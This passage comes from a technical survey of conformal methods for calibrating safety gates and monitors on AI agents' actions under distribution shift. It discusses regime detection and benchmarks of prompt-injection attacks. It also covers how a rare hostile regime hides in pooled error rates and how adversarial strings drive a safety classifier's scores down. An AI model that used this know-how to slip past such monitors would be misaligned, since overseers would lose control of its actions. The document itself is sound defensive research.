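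The weight of the new case limits how low a target the method can certify. Suppose a kind of case grows from 1% of proposals to about half, so that 10 of 1,000 calibration cases have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, for a total of 1,990. If the new case also has a weight of 100, the left side of the formula is at least 100/2,090, or 4.8%, even if the gate permits no unsafe calibration case. The gate must therefore block the new case if the target is below 4.8%. To certify a 1% target for such a case, the operator would need about 4,975 calibration cases with the same mix. If a kind of case never occurs in calibration, its density ratio is infinite and no calibration set drawn from the same distribution is large enough.

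The method also relies on correct density ratios and on a given proposal being as likely to be unsafe after the shift as before it. It therefore can't correct for concept shift, which changes that likelihood.

Barber and colleagues propose fixed weights for operators who don't know the density ratio but expect old cases to be less relevant. For example, each case could have 99% of the weight of the one after it. Their bound on lost coverage uses a weighted average of the distances, so old and distant cases add little to it. In their test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version's coverage stayed close to it.

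Fixed weights don't weaken the guarantee if the data are exchangeable, but they reduce the amount of usable data. If each case has 99% of the weight of the one after it, the weights of even an endless log add up to only 99 times the weight of the new case, so the lowest error rate the method can certify is 1%.

### When the estimated weights collapse

An operator rarely knows the density ratio but can estimate it without safety labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell calibration cases from deployment cases. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is 80/20, or 4.

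*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this approach on four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. The aim was to restore 90% coverage after a shift, meaning that the prediction set contains the right label for 90% of prompts. Leong used logistic regression to estimate the ratios from each safety classifier's internal representation of a prompt, a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

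For three of the four safety classifiers, the logistic regression separated calibration prompts from deployment prompts perfectly. It gave all 300 calibration prompts almost no chance of coming from deployment, so each received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights cannot correct for the shift, and coverage hardly improved. For Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, coverage fell from 89% to 17.5% on paraphrased harmful prompts, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. Reweighting helped much more with the fourth classifier, DeBERTa, a much smaller model whose coverage on the same shift rose from 39.5% to 78.5%.

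The effective sample size, a common warning sign, fails to reveal this collapse. Opoku and Banahene monitor this quantity, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with weights of 100 and 1, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of only about 39. But the effective sample size is largest when all the weights are equal, so Leong's collapsed cases scored 300 out of 300, which looks ideal.

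Leong also gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1 instead of its estimated weight. With perfect separation, that estimate would probably have been at the upper limit of 10. The 300 calibration prompts had a total weight of 30, so the original method could not have certified an error rate below 10/(30 + 10), or 25%. It would have returned both labels for every prompt, and a gate would have blocked every action, so the operator would have noticed the failure.

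The collapse was at least partly due to overfitting. For one affected classifier, Text-Moderation, Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into two groups. The logistic regression separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on new data. Operators can run the same check before relying on estimated weights.

Compressing each representation to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, partly fixed the problem. On jailbreak prompts from public collections, this raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% and that of ShieldGemma, another large classifier, from 69% to 89.5%. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both classifiers' weights did. Leong didn't test whether compression restores coverage on the other shifts.

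These results are better evidence about the weights than about how well the repair would work in a gate. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the test included a change in labels that density ratios for prompts can't correct. Leong also didn't measure the size of the prediction sets. Some of the improvement may have come from returning both labels more often, which for a gate would mean more blocked or escalated actions.

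### When the agent's own policy causes the shift

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a shift for which the developer doesn't have to estimate the density ratio. The shift occurs when a developer retrains an agent to perform better, and the agent then chooses different actions in the same situations. An agent's policy is the probability it gives each action in a given situation. If the developer can compute these probabilities under both the old and new policies, dividing one by the other gives the ratio for any action.

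The method starts from an old policy whose risk is already within the target. It then limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. For a cap β, the agent gives each action the smaller of its new probability and β times its old one, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With the firm's assistant and β = 2, this gives:

| Action | Old policy | New policy | Ratio | After capping and rescaling |
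| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the user first | 70% | 20% | 0.3 | 27.8% |
| Send without the last sheet | 29% | 50% | 1.7 | 69.4% |
| Send the whole spreadsheet | 1% | 30% | 30 | 2.8% |

The capped policy keeps most of the new policy's preference for sending the safer version, but it rarely sends the whole spreadsheet. To apply the cap, the agent can draw an action from the new policy and sometimes reject it and draw again. Here it would keep about 7% of the draws that send the whole spreadsheet and every draw of any other action.

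To choose β, the method starts with a very low cap, which reproduces the old policy, and raises it step by step. At each step it reweights the losses recorded under the old policy to estimate the risk of the capped policy, and adds an allowance for the unseen next case. It stops before the estimate exceeds α. It starts from the safe end because the risk may not rise steadily with β, and choosing the loosest cap that passed would favour caps whose risk was underestimated.

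Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β changes when one calibration case replaces another. If β changes by 2% on average and the losses are at most 1, a 5% target gives a bound of 6.9%. The theorem requires exact weights, but these take too much computation after several rounds of retraining, so the experiments use approximations.

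In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biological design task, some of which broke the task's rules. Without a cap, the share of rule-breaking proposals soon rose above 80%. The method limited this share, and with a loose target the model found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. None of the experiments involved a tool-using agent.

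The guarantee covers only changes in the agent's policy. If the situations change, for example when the assistant starts receiving emails with planted instructions, the calculated ratio leaves out part of the shift. The operator also needs the action probabilities of both policies, which a company selling access to a model may not provide.

### Thresholds that allow for a bounded shift

An operator who can't measure a shift may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. A robust threshold is strict enough to meet the target for every shift within that limit.

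Given a limit on the total variation distance, the operator subtracts the limit from the target. If the distance is at most 2 points, calibrating to 3% keeps the expected loss below 5%, and this takes at least 33 cases. Given a limit on the density ratio, the operator divides the target by the limit. If no labelled case is more than five times as likely in deployment as in calibration, the expected loss can be at most five times as high, so calibrating to 1% keeps it below 5%, and this takes at least 99 cases.

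Dividing the target by the density ratio works better than subtracting the total variation distance when rare cases become common. If one kind of case grows from 1% of proposals to 50%, the total variation distance is at least 49 percentage points, and subtracting that from a 5% target leaves nothing. The density ratio for those cases is 50, so the operator can divide the 5% target by 50 and calibrate to 0.1%, which requires at least 999 cases. The gate will then block many more safe actions, even during long periods without a shift. Barber and colleagues cite 2020 work by Cauchois and colleagues that applies the same idea to f-divergences, a wider family of measures of the difference between distributions.

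The limit on the size of the shift has to come from outside the unlabelled data. Records of the proportion of past actions that were unsafe may justify a limit on label shift, but we can't use any log to rule out a new version of the payment tool.

For attacks, an operator can instead limit what the attacker can change. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the loss on each calibration case with the largest loss that any allowed change could cause. Suppose the firm rewrites each unsafe calibration email in ten ways, such as changing its tone or splitting up the addresses, and records the lowest score among the original and its rewrites. If it sets λ from these lowest scores with a 5% target, then on average at most 5% of unsafe emails will have a version that the gate permits. This guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the most effective of the ten rewrites, but a different kind of rewrite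 could break it.

Ray also adds a margin to the threshold for attacks that change the judge's input by a limited amount. The margin is useful only if such an attack can't move the score very far. Leong reviewed 22 harmful prompts to which an attack had added a string of characters designed to fool the DeBERTa classifier. In 20 of them, the string lowered the classifier's score from at least 0.95 to at most 0.01. The attacked prompts then scored like harmless ones, so no threshold on that score could separate the two.

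## What is lost when regimes carry no labels?

A log can record which past actions were unsafe without recording the operating regime each one came from. Suppose 10% of the assistant's proposals at the building firm come after it has read an email with planted instructions. Reviewers have labelled every proposal safe or unsafe, but nobody has recorded which ones came after such an email. The operator can then calibrate the gate only on the pooled log, and a guarantee for the pool allows a much higher error rate in this hostile regime.

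### How an average hides a rare regime

A gate with a 1% target for joint harm may permit 10 unsafe actions in 1,000 proposals. Of those proposals, 100 come from the hostile regime. If all 10 permitted unsafe actions occur there, the joint harm rate is 10% in that regime and zero among the other 900 proposals. In general, if a regime makes up a share p of cases, a pooled bound of α allows an error rate of up to α/p within it.

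Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. He notes that neither group would be happy to hear the error rate described as 5%.

The share p is a share of the cases over which the error rate is averaged, which for the miss rate are the unsafe proposals. If the hostile regime accounts for 60% of unsafe proposals, a pooled miss rate of 5% allows a miss rate of up to 8.3% in the hostile regime and up to 12.5% in ordinary work. An operator who bounds the pooled miss rate may therefore have weaker protection in the ordinary regime.

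A hidden error rate matters most when the regime lasts. If an attacker keeps the assistant in the hostile regime for a week, the gate's joint harm rate for that week can be 10%. Dividing the 1% target by ten protects against this without regime labels, as it does for any shift with a density ratio of at most ten. Calibrating the gate to 0.1% on the pooled log keeps joint harm at or below 1% in every regime that supplies at least a tenth of cases, but the log must contain at least 999 cases.

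### Calibrating each regime separately

If the log has regime labels, the operator can set a separate threshold for each regime, using only that regime's cases. This is Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. The rank argument still holds because past cases from a regime are exchangeable with the next case from that regime. Vovk proves that the error probability stays within the target in every category, which here means every regime. The categories can also depend on the safety label, so calibrating on unsafe cases alone is a special case of the method.

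Separate thresholds for each regime allow separate error targets, such as 5% in a test system and 0.5% in the live one. They also protect against changes in how often each regime occurs. If the error rate is at most 1% in every regime, it is at most 1% in any mixture of them, provided that the distribution of cases within each regime stays the same.

Each regime needs its own minimum number of cases, which is 99 for a 1% target. A regime that supplies a tenth of proposals reaches that minimum after about 990 proposals in total. The strict pooled threshold needs slightly more, but separate thresholds give a more useful gate. With 1,000 proposals, the strict pooled threshold has to block every unsafe case in the log. Separate thresholds have to block every unsafe case only among the 100 hostile cases, and can let through up to 8 among the other 900.

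Bounding the miss rate takes longer. If a regime supplies 4 of the firm's 40 unsafe proposals a month, the firm needs about two years to collect 99 from that regime. The firm must also know which regime is current at each decision, or the gate can't apply the right threshold.

### Argument roles as a stand-in for regimes

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem inside a single tool call. A call that sends an email has arguments such as a recipient and a body. Text from a webpage or an incoming email may influence the body but should never set the recipient. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each argument a role, such as target (where the action goes), credential, command or content. An argument counts as violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's intent. The error rate for a role is the share of its arguments that are both violated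 and permitted, which is a joint harm rate for arguments instead of proposals.

In their data, targets made up about 12% of arguments. A 1% limit on all arguments therefore allowed an error rate of about 8% among targets.

Rahman and colleagues prove that pooled data can't certify a rare role by constructing two systems that produce identical logs. In both systems, every call has ten arguments, one of which is the recipient. In a tenth of calls, planted text alters one argument, which is always part of the content in system A and always the recipient in system B. The judge scores whole calls, and its scores have the same distribution for altered and unaltered calls. The log records only each call's score and the share of its arguments that were both altered and permitted.

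Any gate calibrated on this log behaves the same way in both systems. If it permits everything, 1% of all arguments are violated and permitted, but no recipients are wrong in A while 10% are wrong in B. To guarantee that at most 1% of recipients are wrong, the gate must keep the pooled rate at or below 0.1%. It then also blocks many harmless calls in A, where no recipients were wrong.

The same proof applies to regimes. Two logs can have the same scores and safety labels even though all the unsafe permitted actions come from ordinary work in one and from the hostile regime in the other. If nothing else in the logs distinguishes the regimes, no analysis can determine which log is which. Roles are easier in practice, because a gate can read an argument's role from the tool's definition. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues therefore measure how much correct labels help.

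### What separate thresholds achieved

Their method, role-stratified conformal risk control, applies conformal risk control to each role separately, giving each its own target and threshold. The score measures how much more an argument resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. If the score is above the threshold, the gate restores a trusted value when it has one, and otherwise rejects or escalates the call.

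Rahman and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in AgentDojo and a similar test suite, InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, a pooled threshold with a 10% limit let through violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's target arguments. On InjecAgent, a pooled threshold with the same limit had an overall error rate of only 2.9% for GPT-4o-mini, but it permitted every target argument that had been attacked. Separate thresholds let through no target violations in either test. (In a single held-out AgentDojo split, zero observed violations is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.1%.)

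They also tried to fix the single threshold by changing its loss function, for example by giving rare roles more weight. With a 1% target, these versions either exceeded it, with error rates of up to 21.2%, or became so strict that the agent completed few of its tasks, as few as 0.4% on one model.

Separate thresholds also greatly reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. Without a gate, the agents completed 35.1% of tasks. With separate thresholds, they completed 9.9% if the gate rejected flagged calls and 25.2% if it restored trusted values. With a simpler rule that used one fixed threshold for all arguments, the corresponding figures were 27.2% and 32.3%, but 2.1% of attacks succeeded. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't measure how an agent would respond to a blocked call. Attackers had also targeted 85% to 94% of the target arguments, a much higher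 share than most operators would see.

The credential role was too rare to certify. Each model had between 0 and 22 credential arguments for calibration, depending on how the data were split. The lowest target that the method could certify for this role averaged 6.7% for the model with the most credential arguments and 63.6% for the model with the fewest. Pooling all six models would give about 91 credential arguments, which would support only a 3% limit at 95% confidence. A 1% limit requires about 300.

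Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrated credentials together with targets and commands. This larger group could meet a 1% target, and the researchers observed no credential violations. But the guarantee covers only the group's average, so the α/p problem also applies within the group. If credentials made up 5% of the group, a 1% bound for the group would allow an error rate as high as 20% among credentials.

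### Certified results and observed results

The guarantee for a role holds if its calibration and deployment arguments are exchangeable. Rahman and colleagues also tested thresholds under new attacks and on other models, where this assumption fails. Without recalibration, the separate thresholds met a 2% limit for targets in all eight changed conditions, while a pooled conformal threshold met it in 57.5% of them on average. The separate thresholds also met the limit in all 24 tests on unfamiliar sets of tools, but the gate blocked or changed 42.2% of harmless arguments in those tests.

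No theorem covers these results. In all eight changed conditions, fixed thresholds for each role, set without conformal calibration, also met the limit, so calibration doesn't explain the results there. They seem to come from separating the roles and using thresholds strict enough to leave a wide margin.

A new guarantee requires labelled cases from the new conditions. After recalibration on such cases, the conformal thresholds met the limit in 97.5% of conditions, compared with 89.4% for the fixed ones. The conformal figure was probably below 100% because recalibration loosened thresholds that had been stricter than necessary. But recalibration can't make up for a poor judge. When Rahman and colleagues removed the attacker's exact wording from the text the score relied on, the score ranked violated arguments worse than chance. The recalibrated gate still met its limit, but only by blocking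 or changing 84% of harmless arguments.

### What inferred labels buy

An operator without regime labels can train a classifier to infer them and then calibrate a threshold within each inferred regime. How much this helps depends on which cases the classifier gets wrong.

Let r be a true regime and s an inferred one. P(s|r) is the share of cases from r that the classifier assigns to s, and P(r|s) is the share of cases assigned to s that really come from r. Calibration keeps the average error rate within s at or below α. By the same reasoning as for the pooled log, the error rate among the cases from r within s is at most α/P(r|s), and it can't exceed 1. Adding up over the inferred regimes gives

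error rate in r ≤ Σₛ P(s|r) · min(1, α/P(r|s)).

Suppose the hostile regime supplies 10% of proposals, the target is 1%, and the classifier is equally accurate in both regimes.

| Classifier accuracy | Hostile share of cases classed as hostile | Hostile share of cases classed as ordinary | Worst-case joint harm rate in the hostile regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 95% | 68% | 0.58% | 6.4% |
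| 99% | 92% | 0.11% | 2.1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01% | 1.1% |

A classifier that is 90% accurate doesn't improve the bound. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are hostile, it classes 820 as ordinary, including 10 of the hostile ones. A 1% error rate allows 8.2 unsafe permits in this group, and all of them could be among those 10. It classes the other 180 as hostile, where the same error rate allows another 1.8 unsafe permits. In total, there could be 10 unsafe permits among the 100 hostile proposals, the same as with no classifier.

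This follows from the formula, because without the limit of 1 the sum always equals α/p, however accurate the classifier is. Inferred labels improve the bound only when cases from the rare regime make up less than α of some inferred regime. Here that requires a classifier accuracy above about 91.7%.

The classifier's misses affect the bound more than its false alarms do. If it detects 99% of hostile cases but also flags 10% of ordinary ones, the bound is 2.9%. If it detects only 90% of hostile cases and flags 1% of ordinary ones, the bound is 10%. An operator should therefore prefer a classifier that flags too many cases, though the gate will then apply the stricter threshold to more ordinary work.

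These worst-case figures assume that the gate's errors are concentrated in the hostile cases the classifier missed. At 90% accuracy, the worst case requires 82% of those missed cases to be unsafe and permitted. If the operator knows that at most 20% of them are unsafe, 0.2 replaces the 1 in the formula and the bound falls from 10% to 3.8%. The worst case is still relevant to attacks, because a message that hides its purpose from the classifier may also hide it from the judge.

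Rahman and colleagues tested a milder version by adding errors to the role labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, 1.9% of targets were violated and permitted, and with 30% wrong, 4.5% were. The errors were probably random, and if so, these results are weak evidence about an attacker who chooses which cases to disguise.

The calculation also assumes that the operator fixed the classifier before calibration and knows its accuracy. Measuring that accuracy requires some cases with true regime labels.

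### Using probabilities instead of labels

A classifier can also report the probability of each regime, which preserves information that a single label discards. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) uses such probabilities to set a different threshold for each case. For a gate that bounds the miss rate, the method gives each regime a value, and the threshold is the average of these values weighted by the regime probabilities. If the values are 0.25 for ordinary work and 0.10 for the hostile regime, a proposal with a 70% chance of being hostile gets a threshold of 0.145.

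If the probabilities are exactly right, the error rate in each true regime approaches the target as the calibration set grows, even though no calibration case has a regime label. The worst case from the previous calculation can't occur, because the probabilities account for everything about a case that affects the gate's decision. Two identical proposals therefore get the same decision, even if one is hostile.

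Those probabilities are hard to obtain. In one experiment, Bairaktari and colleagues predicted people's incomes and tried to equalize coverage across 31 US states without using the state at test time. Their method came closest to the target on average, but they had trained its model of state membership on data from 10,000 people per state, labelled by state. In a second experiment, on toxic comments, the method gave the best results when the calibration set averaged more than 500 cases per group. With 250, calibrating separately for toxic and non-toxic comments worked better.

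The proven error margin is also too wide for most gates. It grows in inverse proportion to a group's share of cases. For a group with a 10% share, 10,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, one term of the margin alone is 29 percentage points, so the theorem can't certify a 1% target.

If nobody has recorded the regimes, the operator needs another source of information. In *Beyond Prediction*, Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) construct sets of plausible values for a hidden quantity without any labels for it. They note that this is impossible without additional structure, so they assume a known model of what each hidden value would produce, such as the number of wildfires at a given level of risk. A gate's operator would need a similar model of what the agent proposes in each regime. The guarantee is again an average, so sets with 95% coverage could miss a regime every time it occurs if it accounts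 for only 4% of cases.

### Why no guarantee can cover every individual case

Ideally, the error rate would be at most α for every individual proposal, and therefore in every regime. Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) and Vovk show that no method can guarantee this and still be useful without assumptions about the distribution. In Vovk's version for classification, the prediction set for almost any case that won't recur exactly must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. If α is 1%, a gate that permits an action only when it can rule out the label "unsafe" could permit any particular new proposal at most 1% of the time, however harmless the proposal was.

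The reason resembles the argument about the two systems. For any harmless proposal, we can imagine a second world in which it and its closest variants are unsafe. If the proposal and these variants are rare enough, the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them, so it is the same in both worlds. A gate that meets the target for every proposal in the second world must nearly always block this one there, so it also nearly always blocks it in the first. The argument doesn't apply to actions that recur exactly, such as listing the contents of the same folder, because the operator can calibrate on their past occurrences.

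Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a weaker requirement that the error rate be at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. Calibrating the whole population to an error rate of αδ meets this requirement, just as calibrating the firm's log to 0.1% did for regimes with a share of at least 10%. They prove that no method does essentially better, measured by the average length of prediction intervals for numerical outcomes. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) also reports that the problem remains inherently difficult when the target is relaxed. To do better than the strict pooled threshold, an operator has to specify which groups matter.

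### Guarantees for chosen groups that overlap

Mondrian calibration requires groups that don't overlap, but a proposal may both concern a foreign client and move money. With ten such yes-or-no features, an operator would have to divide the log into 1,024 groups, most of them nearly empty. A simple alternative is to calibrate a threshold for each feature and apply the strictest one relevant to the proposal. This protects every group, but the gate may block many more safe actions than necessary.

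Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead fit one threshold that depends on all the groups a case belongs to. For the firm's gate, the threshold might start at 0.30 and fall by 0.08 for foreign clients and by 0.12 for actions that move money. The threshold for a transfer to a foreign client would then be 0.10.

The method finds these numbers by quantile regression, which fits a curve with a given share of cases below it. The operator fits the curve to the scores of the unsafe calibration cases and the new proposal, which is treated as unsafe too. At the best fit, changing any one group's contribution cannot improve the result. Ignoring cases exactly at the threshold, this happens only when a share α of the unsafe cases in each group score below the threshold. Because the new proposal was included in the fit on the same terms as the other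 cases, exchangeability implies that its probability of being a miss is also at most α in each group.

A group's miss rate can fall well below the target, in which case the gate blocks more actions than the target requires. With n unsafe calibration cases and no tied scores, the shortfall is at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of cases. With three groups, 1,000 unsafe cases and a group with a 10% share, it is at most 3 percentage points, so a 5% target gives a miss rate between 2% and 5%. With 200 unsafe cases, the limit rises to 15 points, which is more than the whole 5% target, so the gate might block everything in that group.

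These guarantees hold on average over calibration sets. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves bounds for the calibration set in hand, but their error margins are again inversely proportional to the group's share. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, their method's error rate stayed close to the target across calibration sets, while the error rate of ordinary quantile regression, which is fitted without the new case, often exceeded it.

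Separate bounds for foreign clients and for money transfers don't imply a bound for money transfers to foreign clients. To get one, the operator must add that combination as its own group. The gate must also be able to determine which groups a proposal belongs to, so the operator can't add "hostile regime" as a group when regimes carry no labels.

The operator can, however, add a visible group that contains the hidden regime. The assistant can follow a planted instruction from an email only after it has opened mail from outside the firm, and the log records when it opens such mail. Suppose 20% of proposals come after outside mail, including all the hostile ones, which are 10% of the total. Hostile proposals then make up half of this group, so a 1% bound on the group's joint harm rate keeps the rate in the hostile regime at or below 2%. Flagging outside mail gives a slightly better bound than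 the classifier with 99% accuracy, because the flag never misses a hostile case.

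## How can the current regime be inferred?

A flag for outside mail shows when the hostile regime is possible, but not whether the assistant is in it now. An operator has to infer that from other evidence in the log, such as alerts from a detector of planted instructions, the judge's scores or the errors that tools return.

An operator who has a list of regimes and knows how often each one produces an alert can track the probability of each regime from one proposal to the next. Without a list, the operator can still detect that something has changed. An operator who only wants to know what share of last month's work was hostile can estimate it without deciding which regime any proposal came from.

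### Tracking a known list of regimes

A hidden Markov model assumes that the next regime depends only on the current one and that each regime has its own fixed probability distribution over observations. A filter uses this model to update the probability of each regime after every observation.

Suppose the building firm's assistant is in either the ordinary or the hostile regime and at each step stays in its current regime with probability 0.98. The detector raises an alert on 5% of ordinary steps and 40% of hostile ones. The probability of the hostile regime is now 0.10.

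The filter first allows for a switch since the last step, which changes the probability to 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 0.116. It then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. If the detector raises an alert, the probability becomes

0.116 × 0.40 / (0.116 × 0.40 + 0.884 × 0.05) = 0.51.

A second alert in a row raises the probability to 0.89. Steps without an alert lower it more slowly, because most steps in both regimes have no alert. It takes four steps without an alert to bring the probability from 0.89 back to 0.50.

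An operator who declares the regime hostile only after two alerts in a row will take about 9 steps on average to detect the change, and will get a false alarm about every 420 steps of ordinary work. Acting on a single alert shortens the delay to 2.5 steps but causes a false alarm every 20 steps.

The inferred probability of the hostile regime also depends on the assumed switching probabilities. If the assistant stays in either regime with probability 0.98, it spends half its time in the hostile regime in the long run. An operator who expects a 10% share would set the probability of entering the hostile regime to about 0.002 instead of 0.02. An alert after a long quiet period then raises the probability of the hostile regime to only 4%, instead of 31%.

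The filter also assumes that alerts are independent within a regime. If the assistant keeps rereading a harmless email containing an odd phrase that triggers the detector every time, the second alert adds no information. The probability should stay near 0.51, but the filter raises it to 0.89.

An operator with some regime-labelled cases can estimate the alert rates by counting. Without labels, the Baum–Welch algorithm can estimate both the alert rates and the switching probabilities from a log. However, it finds unnamed statistical patterns, which may separate mornings from afternoons instead of ordinary work from hostile work.

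Learned switching models use neural networks to describe more complicated behaviour within each regime. *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty* (Lu, Findling and colleagues, 2025) combines such a model with conformal intervals that widen after a miss and narrow after a success. On three time series, including US unemployment, the 90% intervals contained the true value 89.3% to 91.0% of the time. These figures are averages over regimes, and Lu and colleagues warn that coverage may not hold within each regime. *Conformal Bandits* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model to infer market regimes when choosing investments. Neither paper tests its method on an agent's actions.

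### Detecting a change without naming it

A change detector compares recent observations with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It can react to a regime that nobody foresaw, but the alarm doesn't show which regime has begun or whether it is harmful.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare the judge's last 100 scores with 100 reference scores by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the gap is at least 30 percentage points.

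This test can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. A kernel two-sample test can compare more detailed data, such as the judge's internal representations of the proposals. It measures how much more closely cases resemble others in their own group than those in the other group. With a suitable measure of similarity, the difference is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

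Both tests are meant for a single comparison. If an operator runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes is 93%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows the same problem in a simulation that recomputes a standard bound with a 10% error rate as each new observation arrives. The share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the allowed error among the repeated tests fixes this but makes real changes harder to detect.

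### Evidence that can be checked at any time

A conformal test martingale is an e-process that avoids the problem of repeated testing. Each new case gets a p-value based on the rank of its score among the scores so far, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

We can think of the method as a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the p-values won't be evenly spread. One such bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p at each step. A p-value of 0.1, which means the new score is higher than about 90% of the others, multiplies the money by 1.4, while a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit.

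By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm at £100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. This bet multiplies the money by at most 1.5 per case, so an alarm takes at least 12 cases.

The martingale needs no safety labels if it uses only proposals or judge scores. But the proposals within one episode aren't exchangeable, because the assistant's next action depends on its previous ones. An operator can avoid this problem by using one score per episode, such as the highest.

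The martingale can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, changed the mix of people in a medical-spending dataset in a way that made prediction intervals more reliable, and a standard martingale still raised an alarm. Their weighted version uses estimated density ratios to adjust for the new mix, so that it reacts only to changes the adjustment can't explain. A second martingale watches the inputs alone and determines when the adjustment should start. Together, the two help to diagnose the change:

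| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too large for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

Two alarms could also mean that both kinds of shift have occurred, for example if the foreign clients and the new payment tool arrive in the same month. The weighted martingale compares predictions with true outcomes, so it needs labels.

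Its false-alarm guarantee requires correct density ratios. If the estimated weights collapse, as they did in Leong's reweighting experiment, an alarm may result from bad weights rather than a harmful change. The guarantee also requires that each new case depend only on which cases came before, not on their order. Prinster and colleagues omitted this condition from earlier versions of the paper and have since added a counterexample with three observations.

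### Testing for a rise in errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly whether the error rate has risen. The operator uses labelled cases from before deployment to compute an upper limit on the old error rate. As labels arrive during deployment, the operator updates a lower limit on the current rate that remains valid however often they check it. The alarm goes off when this lower limit exceeds the old upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if the upper limit on the firm's old joint harm rate is 1.5% and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the alarm goes off once the lower limit on the current rate exceeds 2.5%.

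The operator chooses the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the guarantee still holds if the deployment distribution keeps changing. Labels may arrive late, and the operator can label a random sample instead of every case.

In tests on images, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the size of a visible change poorly predicted its harm. Moving handwritten digits within the frame makes little difference to a human reader but consistently caused more errors in a neural network trained on centred digits. Adding fog to photographs reduced the coverage of prediction sets consistently only at the strongest of three levels.

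When the distribution keeps changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent increase. Suppose the gate has a 1% joint harm rate for 10,000 proposals, and the rate then jumps to 10%. The average reaches 2% only after another 1,250 proposals, during which the gate permits about 125 unsafe actions. Restarting the test each month would reveal the increase sooner, but the operator would have to divide the allowed false-alarm probability among the months.

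Prinster and colleagues compared detection times on three datasets with concept shift, allowing each method at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The martingales took 115 to 192 cases on average, while the test for a rise in errors took 475 to 813. The difference was much smaller when they required an average of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm: the martingales took 102 to 157 cases, and the fastest version of the error test took 111 to 193. Detection is easier for the martingales because they can react to any change, not just a harmful one.

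| Method | What it detects | Limits false alarms at all times? | Needs outcome labels? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a moving window | Change in scores | No | No |
| Kernel two-sample test on a moving window | Change in representations | No | No |
| Conformal test martingale on inputs or scores | Any departure from exchangeability | Yes | No |
| Weighted conformal test martingale | Change that reweighting can't explain | Yes, if the weights are correct | Yes |
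| Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk test | Rise in the error rate | Yes | Yes |

Operators often have few labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements them with another model's predictions on unlabelled cases. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to detect a rise in errors from inputs alone. Such a method relies on inputs predicting errors as they did before, so it can miss concept shift.

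### How long detection takes

Leong measured how quickly a Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector reacts when the prompts sent to a safety classifier change. The experiment covered 800 combinations of four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the detector on 50 streams without a change.

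Leong counted a combination as a success if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change produced no alarm. The detector succeeded in 694 of 800 combinations (86.8%). In the other 106, it raised an alarm before the change, on the unchanged stream, or both. It eventually raised an alarm on all 800 changed streams, so every failure was a false alarm, not a missed change.

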